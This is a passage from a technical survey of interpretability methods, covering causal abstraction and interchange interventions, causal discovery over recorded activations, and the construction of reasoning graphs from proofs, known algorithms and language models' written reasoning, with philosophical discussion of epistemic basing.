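| Source 1000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with the source's r3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To give the base the source's r3 while keeping c and x4 fixed, we have to change p from 1 to 0. The output then becomes 0, as the chain predicts. This works for all 256 pairs, so accuracy for r3 rises from 50% to 100%. But the network never combines p with c when it runs normally. The experimenter does this when translating the new r3 back into a value for p.

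### Any algorithm for any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a general result of this kind. Its theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
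5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has an alignment map that makes it correctly predict the result of every swap. The proof constructs the map layer by layer. The second assumption ensures that a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can compute every variable in the algorithm from them, even variables the network never computes. The third ensures that, for any swap, some state produces the answer the algorithm requires, so the map only has to translate the swapped variables into such a state.

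The original parity network breaks the second assumption because its sixteen inputs produce only four hidden states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the chain will pass the swaps in that network. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, as the version with c shows. It also breaks the second assumption, with eight hidden states for sixteen inputs, but the chain's r3 still passes every swap.

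The paper also reports experiments, because a map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn in practice. One experiment trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects, with each object represented by four numbers, and then tested different kinds of alignment map on it. With linear maps, the accuracy of the natural causal model fell considerably in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers came from the choice of map. Even in an untrained network with random parameters, the most flexible map reached over 80% accuracy.

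The other experiments used the "Mary and John" task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model had a single internal variable, recording whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In untrained models of every size, a non-linear map reached 100% accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training.

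The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, since they can't do the task. They are still a direct counterexample to the auditor's argument, because a network that gives wrong answers can't be producing right ones by the proposed method, however well it scores on swaps.

An auditor can easily guard against this mistake by also checking the network's ordinary answers, which the definition of causal abstraction requires anyway. Copying an input's activations into a run on the same input changes nothing, so an untrained model must fail on these pairs whenever its ordinary answer is wrong. A random sample of pairs will rarely include them. This check doesn't help with a trained network that solves the task, where the theorem may still apply.

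The flexible maps sometimes failed too. One algorithm tested on the task with two pairs of objects stores a copy of the first object and does everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present in the network but the map was too small to use it.

### Limiting the map

The obvious fix is to allow only simple maps. A rotation, for example, can't turn p and c into p XOR c, because XOR is not linear. The Pythia experiments give some support for this. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose at roughly the same rate as the model's own. Simpler non-linear maps also gradually became sufficient as training went on, which again suggests that training makes the variable easier to find.

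Restricting the maps to linear ones is hard to justify. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges that its results make linear maps look better, but gives no formal reason to prefer them. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. The paper also mentions cases where swapping a linear subspace seems to change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, though researchers disagree about how to interpret these cases.

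A linear map can also miss real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, since most of the searches they list were for linear representations.

### Testing on new inputs

Even with a simple map, tests can miss a mistake if their inputs are too limited. Suppose a network copies the first of two input bits to its output and ignores the second, and the two bits always agree in the test data. We could then propose a causal model with one input, one internal variable and one output, and align its input with the second bit. Its predictions are right on 00 and 11, and setting the internal variable has the predicted effect, so it passes every test even though it has the wrong bit as the cause.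 On the input 10, it predicts 0 but the network returns 1.

Adding a condition to the causal model, such as "only when the two bits agree", would make its predictions true, and explanations that hold only for typical inputs can be useful. But the model would still have the wrong bit as the cause. Testing on new inputs can reveal such a mistake, especially if they separate things that always occurred together before.

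*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports such a test. Its non-linear maps worked on ordinary held-out examples, but on the "Mary and John" task they failed when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. A variable for the order of the names shouldn't depend on which names they are, so the learned maps probably relied on particular names. The models may still have such a variable, since an overly flexible map could miss it.

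### Finding where the hypothesis holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues therefore sort inputs into groups, or "buckets", within which nearly all swaps succeed. They used this method to separate the ends of the list from the middle in Gemma.

They also used the groups to improve a causal model. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", which is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between tokens. Their first causal model had only one variable, the final answer. At one early place in the network, swaps for this variable were about 78% accurate.

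The inputs there fell into two groups, depending on whether A and B were both true. When they aren't both true, the answer is C, so an activation that tracks only C looks like the final answer. Li and colleagues therefore added "A and B" as a separate variable and found a place where swaps for it worked almost perfectly. Repeating the procedure then recovered the first form of the function.

However, high accuracy within a group can be misleading. In the second group, A and B are both true, so the answer is always "true" and no swap within the group should change it. The same problem affects Li and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where they looked for the language spoken in a given city. They used a version of distributed alignment search that tries to leave other facts about the city unchanged. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking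 cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would also count as correct. They conclude that the activations they found don't represent language in general.

Groups like these help most when the variable takes several values inside them, as with the four list positions in Gemma. An auditor should also check the groups on new inputs, because almost any hypothesis will fit some selection of examples.

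### Putting bounds on the score

Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number from a few thousand swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds statistical bounds. For n randomly sampled swaps, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. If a researcher tests fifty places in the network and reports the best, a simple correction divides δ by fifty, which widens the margin to 6.2 points.

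These figures assume that the researcher fixes n in advance, but people often watch the score and stop when it looks convincing. Asiaee uses bounds that stay valid no matter how often the researcher checks the score. In his experiments, a bound that adapts to the variation in the data needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simplest bound.

The bounds apply only to the kind of swap the researcher chose, so a score means very little without a description of the swaps. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, one of which kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. This version agreed with the original network 99.0% of the time when each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

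Asiaee states that the bounds describe how precisely the score was estimated and can't show whether the causal model captures the right structure. For example, the perfect score of an untrained Pythia model could have very tight bounds.

### Control and prediction

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping between physical states and the program's states, then implementation is trivial. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between the parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this requirement precise by proposing that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after recoding the system's variables. They recognise that the theorem threatens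 their account too, because nothing limits how contrived the recoding can be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard begin their defence by pointing out that an alignment map lets an experimenter change one high-level variable while leaving the others alone, and predict the result. On a well-known account of causal explanation, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation. If the aim is only to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, they are inclined to accept that any network meeting the condition implements the computation. On this view, the theorem is partly good news, because it shows how to control a network through familiar concepts.

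Usually, though, people have seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should manage the same task with arrows once she can tell up from down. This prediction works only if the arrows affect the right internal variable. An alignment map that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect that they will.

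Prediction therefore gives a reason to limit the map, whether or not linear maps are simpler or more convenient. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency. They add that the right limits may differ between kinds of system, so linear maps could suit artificial networks but not brains.

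The parity network with the unused copy of x3 shows that a model can give an experimenter full control over a network's output, as the chain does through r3, and still predict that output wrongly. If the copy, c, breaks and always stays at 0, the alignment map gives r3 = 1 XOR 0 = 1 on the input 1011, so the chain predicts an output of 1 XOR 1 = 0. The network still returns 1 because it never uses c. The tree predicts this correctly, so it is the better account of how the network gets its answers, even though both models passed every swap.

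## Causal graphs learned from recorded activations

Researchers can swap internal states to test a causal model they already have, or use an algorithm to generate one from recorded activations. For the second approach, they run the network on many inputs and record the same features each time, producing a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The algorithm searches for a sparse acyclic graph in which each feature's parents predict its value well. Statisticians call this causal discovery, and they developed it for situations where experiments are too expensive, too risky or unethical.

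### Getting arrows from a table

The table contains no interventions, so the algorithm needs assumptions to infer causal arrows from it. A common one is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning anything that affects two recorded variables is also in the table. Another is the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it, given the values of its parents. In the graph A → B → C, for example, A provides no further information about C once we know B.

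*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains that the faithfulness assumption is the converse of the Markov condition. Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to come from the structure of the graph. It fails when two effects cancel. In the toy model of self-repair, y = x + f and f = −x, so x and y are unrelated in the data even though x feeds directly into y.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the data may not determine the direction of every edge. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent given B.

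A weak dependence can also look like independence in a limited sample. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) tested causal discovery under nearly ideal conditions in *Since Faithfulness Fails*. They generated data from graphs with only five variables, fitted neural networks of the same form as those that produced the data, and scored every possible graph. With 8,000 samples, they recovered 35 of 90 graphs, and on average almost 25% of the edges were wrong.

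### DAGMA and the acyclicity constraint

There are 29,281 acyclic graphs on five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, so scoring every graph soon becomes impossible. Continuous structure learning turns the search into an optimisation problem. If X is the table and W_ij is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, the linear version minimises

‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁ subject to h(W) = 0

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights and so favours fewer arrows. The function h is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, use

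h(W) = −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

where d is the number of variables, W∘W squares every entry of W, and s is a constant large enough to keep the determinant positive. With two variables and s = 1, this becomes −log(1 − w₁₂²w₂₁²). If both weights are 0.5, h is about 0.065, and if either is zero, h is zero. DAGMA starts without any arrows and minimises a weighted sum of the score and h. It then repeats this with less and less weight on the score, so that cycles become too costly to keep.

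An older function by Zheng and colleagues, tr(e^{W∘W}) − d, is also zero only for acyclic graphs, but long cycles add very little to its value. Bello and colleagues calculate that a cycle of 13 variables with weights of 1 gives a value of about 10⁻⁹, which most programs would treat as zero.

An acyclic graph that predicts the data well isn't necessarily causal. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) raises this objection to Zheng and colleagues' method, and Bello and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a learned edge is causal.

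The units of measurement can even reverse an arrow. Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the prediction error is the variance of the first variable plus whatever remains of the second:

| Units | Error with A → B | Error with B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| A multiplied by 3 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 |
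| Both rescaled to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

The algorithm finds the right arrow in the first case, finds the wrong one in the second, and favors neither direction in the third. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that variance tends to grow along the causal order in simulated data, which explains much of the success of some of these methods on benchmarks. This matters for features because the scale of their activations is partly a convention. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its contribution per unit of activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

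*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such problems on graphs with ten variables. Each edge that had to be added, removed or reversed to correct a result counted as one error. The linear version of DAGMA averaged 1.2 errors on suitable data, 8.4 with hidden common causes, 17.9 after rescaling to equal variances, and 19.0 on nonlinear data. Random graphs had about 26 to 28 errors. Yi and colleagues still consider continuous methods fairly robust except to rescaling, because these methods usually did at least as well as the alternatives.

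### Why activations strain the assumptions

Suppose a network computes two features from the same token, one for France and one for cities. Both are active on "Paris" and neither is active on "the", so they correlate. Both are computed from earlier activations of that token, and neither influences the other. If those earlier activations aren't in the table of recorded activations, they are a hidden common cause, and the algorithm may well draw an arrow between the two features.

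Recording more of the network creates a different problem, because many activations are then exact functions of others. For example, the true graph might be A → B → C, where B is always twice A and C also depends on unrecorded values. The graph implies that A and C are independent given B. But because A determines B exactly, B and C are also independent given A, which the graph does not imply.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses an example of this kind to show that the classic PC algorithm becomes unreliable. PC starts with a line between every two variables and removes a line when it finds that the two variables are independent given some of the others. Here it would correctly remove the line between A and C, but it would also wrongly remove the one between B and C, leaving C unconnected. Some methods allow for exact relationships,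 but the earlier ones reviewed in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) can't determine the direction of every causal link and don't handle hidden common causes.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) points out that XOR also violates faithfulness. If all sixteen inputs to the parity network are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whether p is 0 or 1. No two of the seven variables correlate, so a linear learner would return a graph with no arrows, although the network has six.

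The order of the layers rules out many possible arrows, because an activation can't influence an earlier layer or another activation in its own layer. For example, a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each has 9,120 possible arrows between its 96 neurons, but only 3,072 of them run from an earlier layer to a later one. If all the recorded features come from one layer, no arrows are possible.

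Some researchers nevertheless fit graphs within a layer. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) learn how features of a token relate to each other and to features of earlier tokens. They interpret the same-token relations as semantic or syntactic. They also prove that the data determine the graph if, among other conditions, the relations are sparse and the data vary enough. But they assume that the activations come from a process in which features in the same layer affect one another, whereas in a forward pass they do not.

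*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) checks a learned graph against the common-sense expectation that a story's background should affect the condition, and both should affect the ending. Passing this test would show that the graph fits the stories, but the network might compute its representations of these parts in a different order.

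### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, wanted to find out which features interact while a model reasons. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and 300 questions from each of three datasets, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each dataset, they did the following:

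1. Record the residual stream at layer 12 and average it over all the tokens of a question.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on each question.
3. Take the 64 features that are active most often and learn a linear graph over them, with penalties for arrows and cycles.

They describe the graph learner as DAGMA-based, but their formula for the cycle penalty is the older one by Zheng and colleagues. The three graphs have 226, 260 and 234 arrows, or 5.5–6.3% of the entries in a 64-by-64 matrix.

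All 64 features come from layer 12, so none of these arrows can represent one feature influencing another within a forward pass. This problem is more basic than the limitation Meherab and colleagues list, which is that reasoning probably spans several layers. The arrows could instead reflect earlier common causes or topics that tend to occur together. Some could also come from the autoencoder, which allows only 13 features to be active at once, so one feature can push another out.

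To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues define a causal fidelity score. They set a feature to zero and measure the average change in the features its arrows point to. They do this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 random ones, divide each chosen feature's effect by a random feature's effect, cap the ratio at 10, and average the results. They compare this with other ways of choosing the 20 features:

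| Features chosen by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Number of outgoing arrows | 5.654 |
| Variance of their activations | 3.382 |
| Size of their activations | 2.479 |
| Chance | 1.032 |

Over 15 paired runs, the differences between the first row and the others are highly significant. But the score doesn't test whether the graph finds features with large effects in GPT-2, let alone whether its individual arrows are correct, because the formula applies the change to the fitted linear model and not to GPT-2. The linear model predicts feature j as the sum of c_i W_ij over its parents i, where c_i is the activation of feature i, so setting c_i to zero changes the prediction by exactly c_i W_ij.

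Suppose the algorithm draws a false arrow from "France" to "city" with a weight of 0.5, and "France" has an activation of 2. Zeroing "France" in the linear model lowers the prediction for "city" by 1, but zeroing it at layer 12 of GPT-2 doesn't change "city" at that layer. The false arrow raises the measured effect just as a true one would.

The comparison also favours features with many arrows, because the same graph is used to choose them and to measure their effects. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap of 10 because random features often have no outgoing arrows. If half the random features had none and the other half had the same effects as the chosen features, the score would be about 5.5. They call their score a lower bound because so many ratios are capped, but an uncapped score would still reflect the missing arrows. They suggest comparing only with random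 features that have outgoing arrows, which would be fairer.

Removing the cycle penalty lowered the score to about 4.2, which Meherab and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. This is weak evidence because the score is again computed from the fitted weights. A direct test of an arrow would need features from two layers. One could change the earlier feature in GPT-2, hold the other features in its layer fixed, and check whether the later feature changes by the predicted amount. To test whether a feature matters for reasoning, one could zero it and see whether GPT-2's answers change.

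### Learning a causal abstraction without a hypothesis

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn both the smaller causal model and the map from neurons to its variables. They assume that all influence between neurons passes through a few hidden factors. For example, if ten neurons each influence the same ten later neurons, the graph needs 100 arrows, but only 20 if the influence passes through a single factor.

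Their argument has several parts, each with its own conditions:

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the model over the neurons | All influence passes through the factors, which have no randomness of their own |
| The data determine the graph over the neurons | No hidden common causes, the Markov condition, faithfulness, and at least two parents per factor |
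| That graph determines each factor's arrows | Each factor has a neuron that feeds only that factor, and another that only that factor feeds |
| The neurons' behaviour determines each factor's values, up to scale and shift | The factors' arrows are known, each factor is a linear function of its parents, and it has a neuron that only it feeds |

The second result comes from earlier work by Lopez and colleagues. The first result matters most here because it covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. It doesn't require faithfulness, but it assumes a system that already has the right factors. Learning those factors from data requires the other conditions too, including the ones that activations tend to violate.

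In simulations that met the structural conditions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when the functions into the factors, the functions out of them, or both were linear. When both were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, as expected, because the theory then allows the learned factors to be arbitrary recodings of the true ones.

Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and they used the method to look for three factors in the 96 activations. The method can use the order of the layers by requiring a factor's parents to come from earlier layers than its children. However, the digits weren't recorded, so they are a hidden common cause of the first-layer neurons.

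One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the results were 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3, compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 5 or 7. Scoring higher than the irrelevant properties is weak evidence, because divisibility by 6 is itself related to divisibility by 2 and by 3. If all the numbers are equally common, a factor that only tracked the final answer would have a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The observed correlation of 0.80 is well above 0.45, which is decent evidence that the networks represent divisibility by 2. The result for divisibility by 3 does not provide similar evidence, and Saulus and colleagues note that the networks may use a different strategy that works only up to a million.

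The method also requires knowing the number of factors in advance, and Saulus and colleagues leave to future work any experiments that change a factor in a trained network. An interchange intervention would be a natural next step. For example, 9 is divisible by 3 but not by 2. If the network combines these two properties to judge divisibility by 6, then replacing the divisibility-by-2 factor in a run on 9 with the one from a run on 4 should make the network answer that 9 is divisible by 6.

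## The reasoning graph and the relation of support

The networks that Saulus and colleagues trained output whether a number is divisible by 6, without justification. A person could justify the answer for 84. It is even, so it is divisible by 2. Its digits add up to 12, so it is divisible by 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 6. A step in a reasoning graph can be a deduction, where the premises guarantee the conclusion, as they do here, or an inference from evidence, where the premises only make the conclusion more probable.

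A reasoning step can be bad even if its premise and conclusion are both true. An example is "The digits of 84 add up to 12, so it is even", because the digits of 39 also add up to 12 and 39 is odd. A data-flow edge shows only that a program uses one value to compute another, so it can be correct even when the first value doesn't support the second. If a faulty program tests whether a number is even by looking at its digit sum, the arrow from the digit sum to the result is correct in the program's computation graph.

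### Premises that work together

Most steps need more than one premise. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, give an example with two:

- Species that resemble each other may be descended from the same ancestor.
- Rhinoceroses resemble horses.
- Therefore, rhinoceroses and horses may be descended from the same ancestor.

In the argument about rhinoceroses, the conclusion follows from the two premises together but not from either alone, so the argument fails if either premise is false. By contrast, if two witnesses separately report the same car at the scene of a crime and one turns out to be lying, the other's report still counts.

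An ordinary directed graph shows two arrows into one node both when two premises support a conclusion together and when each supports it separately, so joint support needs extra notation. Dalvi and colleagues number the sentences and write "sent2 & sent5 -> int1", which means that sentences 2 and 5 together entail the first intermediate conclusion. A causal model doesn't need this notation, because the function at each node already determines whether its parents work together or separately.

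### Support and causation

Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, and the grass is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 20% of dry ones. The grass is then wet on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of mornings. On those mornings, the probability that it rained is (0.3 × 0.9) / 0.41, or about 66%, compared with 30% on all mornings. Wet grass is therefore evidence of rain, although rain causes wet grass and not the reverse.

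If A makes B more probable, then B also makes A more probable, so the direction of the edge between them in a reasoning graph depends on which claim the reasoner starts from. Someone who heard rain in the night could infer that the grass is wet, and someone who sees wet grass could infer that it rained.

Evidence can also stop supporting a conclusion when we learn something new. If we learn that a sprinkler soaked the lawn all night, and that it runs whatever the weather, the probability of rain goes back to 30%. A valid deduction doesn't have this weakness, since no further fact could invalidate the proof that 84 is divisible by 6.

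A language model might take in "the grass is wet" and output "it probably rained". A causal model of its internals might have an arrow from a variable for wet grass to a variable for rain. This arrow would point the same way as the argument, from premise to conclusion, and opposite to causation in the weather. But the language model might instead have memorised the two phrases as a pair. Then no such variables need exist, and the argument would be just as good.

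### The reason for which someone believes something

People can also know a good argument for a belief but hold it because of something else. Philosophers who study knowledge discuss this in terms of the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts this with a brain lesion that makes beliefs pop into someone's head. The lesion is a reason why she has the beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for them.

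A well-known case by Keith Lehrer is harder to judge. The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in his fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument that shows this. He recognises that the argument is correct, but he wants all eight murders solved so badly that it alone would not have convinced him. Lehrer thinks that the argument can still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replies that if the belief comes solely from the cards, the lawyer doesn't know that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. Lehrer and Goldman could agree about every node and edge of the argument and still disagree about whether the lawyer knows this.

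On causal accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. Blake-Turner notes that these accounts remain popular despite the problem of deviant causal chains. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled and spills hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

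Kevin McCain tries to solve this problem with interventions. On his account, a reason must be a direct cause of the belief, meaning that changing the reason while the other causes stay fixed would change the belief. The reasons must also be enough to maintain the belief without its other direct causes. Seeing Sylvia therefore does not count as a reason, because it affects the belief only through the spilled tea and the pain. But the account also excludes ordinary chains of reasoning. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, the account implies that her belief in t is not based on p. This is less of a problem for a reasoning graph, where the edges still lead from p through q to t.

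Ru Ye proposes a different solution in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. On this view, the reason has to cause the belief, and it has to do so because the person believes that the reason supports the belief. The man with the tea doesn't meet this condition, because he doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a painful leg.

Other accounts don't require the reason to have caused the belief. Marshall Swain also counts reasons that would have caused the belief if its actual causes had been absent, so his account agrees with Lehrer's verdict on the lawyer. Joseph Tolliver objects with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. Given the law that connects them, each figure supports the other. If she lost the measurement but kept both beliefs, her belief about the period would sustain her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore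 seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on the period, even though she calculated the period from the length.

Doxastic accounts of basing require only that the person believes the reason is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a cult leader convinces Ezekiel that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It is implausible that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists two further options. Basing could depend on whether the person would revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason, or on what they would say to defend the belief.

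These theories are about people, but they help separate two questions about a language model's written reasoning. If a model's reasons are whatever it would output to defend its answer, its written reasoning is enough to identify them. On a causal account, we also have to test whether the reasons affect the answer. An auditor who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs usually needs the causal information.

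### Graphs from correct answers

People can construct a reasoning graph without looking at a model, because the graph doesn't have to describe anyone's actual thinking. A graph taken from a correct proof or a worked solution is a reference reasoning graph.

Dalvi and colleagues built 1,840 such graphs for school science questions, with 5,881 steps in total. Each is a tree whose nodes are sentences. The leaves are known facts, the inner nodes are intermediate conclusions, and the root restates the question and its answer as one claim. Each step must be a single inference, with a conclusion that "a person would typically infer" from the sentences directly below it. The annotators also tried to include everything a young child would need to know. A tree took about 20 minutes to write, and a second person then reviewed its steps.

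Even with such detailed guidelines, a question can have more than one correct tree. For example, three facts can lead to the answer in one step, or two of them can lead to an intermediate conclusion that combines with the third. Dalvi and colleagues trained a language model to write trees from the correct facts and compared its output with the reference trees. Only 35.6% matched, but when people judged a sample of 50 trees, they found 58% valid. Scoring against a single reference tree can therefore miss a large share of correct reasoning. Researchers who look for a reference reasoning graph in a model's activations face the same problem, since the model may use another correct derivation.

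In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) had two language models write the graphs. They gave both models the same question, correct answer and numbered pieces of evidence, and asked them to reconstruct a minimal derivation. Qin and colleagues then measured each graph's depth, the number of nodes on the longest path to the answer. For example, finding out which of two films came out first requires looking up two release years and comparing them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is 2.

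GPT and Gemini produced graphs of the same depth for 65.6% of the 6,550 questions, and the rank correlation between their depths was only 0.48. Two people compared the graphs for 40 questions. Neither preferred GPT's graphs more often than Gemini's, so Qin and colleagues used only Gemini's. This is a reasonable way to choose an annotator, but it doesn't show that the depth of Gemini's graph is the true depth of a question.

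### Graphs from a known algorithm

If the task has a known algorithm, one can avoid most of these choices by running the algorithm and recording every step. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did this for multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The nodes are the values that the algorithm computes, and an edge means that one value is an argument of the function that produces another. One of their examples is 7 × 49. With the operations they allow, long multiplication goes like this:

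| Value | How the algorithm gets it | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 |
| 3 | last digit of 63 | 2 |
| 6 | carry from 63 | 2 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 |
| 343 | 34 followed by 3 | 4 |

A value's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input digit. The graph's depth is its highest layer, which is 4 here.

Dziri and colleagues call this a "computation graph". It is the computation graph of long multiplication, but the language models they tested have a different one, whose nodes are activations. For those models, it serves as a reference reasoning graph if we read each value as a claim ("the carry is 6") and each operation as the step that justifies it. The graph also depends on the algorithm, since calculating 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 − 7 gives the same answer through different intermediate values.

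They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. For a closer look, they had models write out the algorithm's steps and compared the written values with the true ones. A value is fully correct if it and everything it depends on are right. Otherwise it falls into one of three groups:

- A local error is a wrong computation from correct values, such as 7 × 9 = 62.
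- A propagation error is a correct computation from a wrong value, such as taking 2 as the last digit of that 62.
- A restoration error is a correct value from a wrong computation. For example, a model might write the carry as 5 and then write 28 + 5 = 34.

Nearly all values in the first layers were fully correct, but the share of correct values fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors, which suggests that the models could do single steps but often failed to combine many of them.

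Restoration errors are more interesting here because the written premises don't support the correct value that follows them. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps. This is good evidence that the answers didn't simply follow from the written steps, but it doesn't show where they came from. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many of the products. A model might also have computed a carry correctly internally and written it down wrongly. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the activations, and they acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between the models' output and the text before it.

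### Graphs from the model's own text

For most questions there is no agreed algorithm, and a model's written reasoning may include false starts and checks that no reference solution contains. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, therefore build the graph from the text itself:

1. Split the text at blank lines.
2. Have another language model, DeepSeek-V3, group neighbouring pieces into steps, which become the nodes. Repeat this several times and keep the grouping that scores best on coherence, separation between steps and length.
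3. For every pair of steps, have DeepSeek-V3 label whether the earlier one supports the later one, contradicts it or is independent of it. Unclear cases count as independent.
4. Repeat the labelling and combine the results.

In the last step, they subtract the share of "contradicts" labels from the share of "supports" labels. They typically draw a supporting edge if the result is at least 0.4 and a contradicting edge if it is −0.3 or lower. With six "supports", one "contradicts" and three "independent" labels, the result is 0.5, so the graph gets a supporting edge. With five, two and three of these labels, the result is 0.3, so the graph gets no edge.

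Xiong and colleagues applied this to models' answers to difficult science questions. Given only the question, Qwen3-32B answered 56.2% correctly, and 83.5% of its steps had more than one outgoing edge. With long worked examples added to the prompt, these figures fell to 50.1% and 28.3%, although the number of steps hardly changed. Across all models and prompts, the correlation between this measure of branching and accuracy was 0.67. This doesn't show that branching improves accuracy, because the prompt and the model's size could affect both. Xiong and colleagues also describe the graphs as evidence about the models' internal reasoning, but they analyzed only the text.

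The meaning of an edge also depends on the instructions to the annotator. A chain of ten steps, each following from the one before, has nine edges if only direct premises count and 45 if every earlier step counts as supporting every later one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by having the annotator choose, for each step, a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to support it but would not be if any were removed. It doesn't allow an edge merely because two steps concern the same topic.

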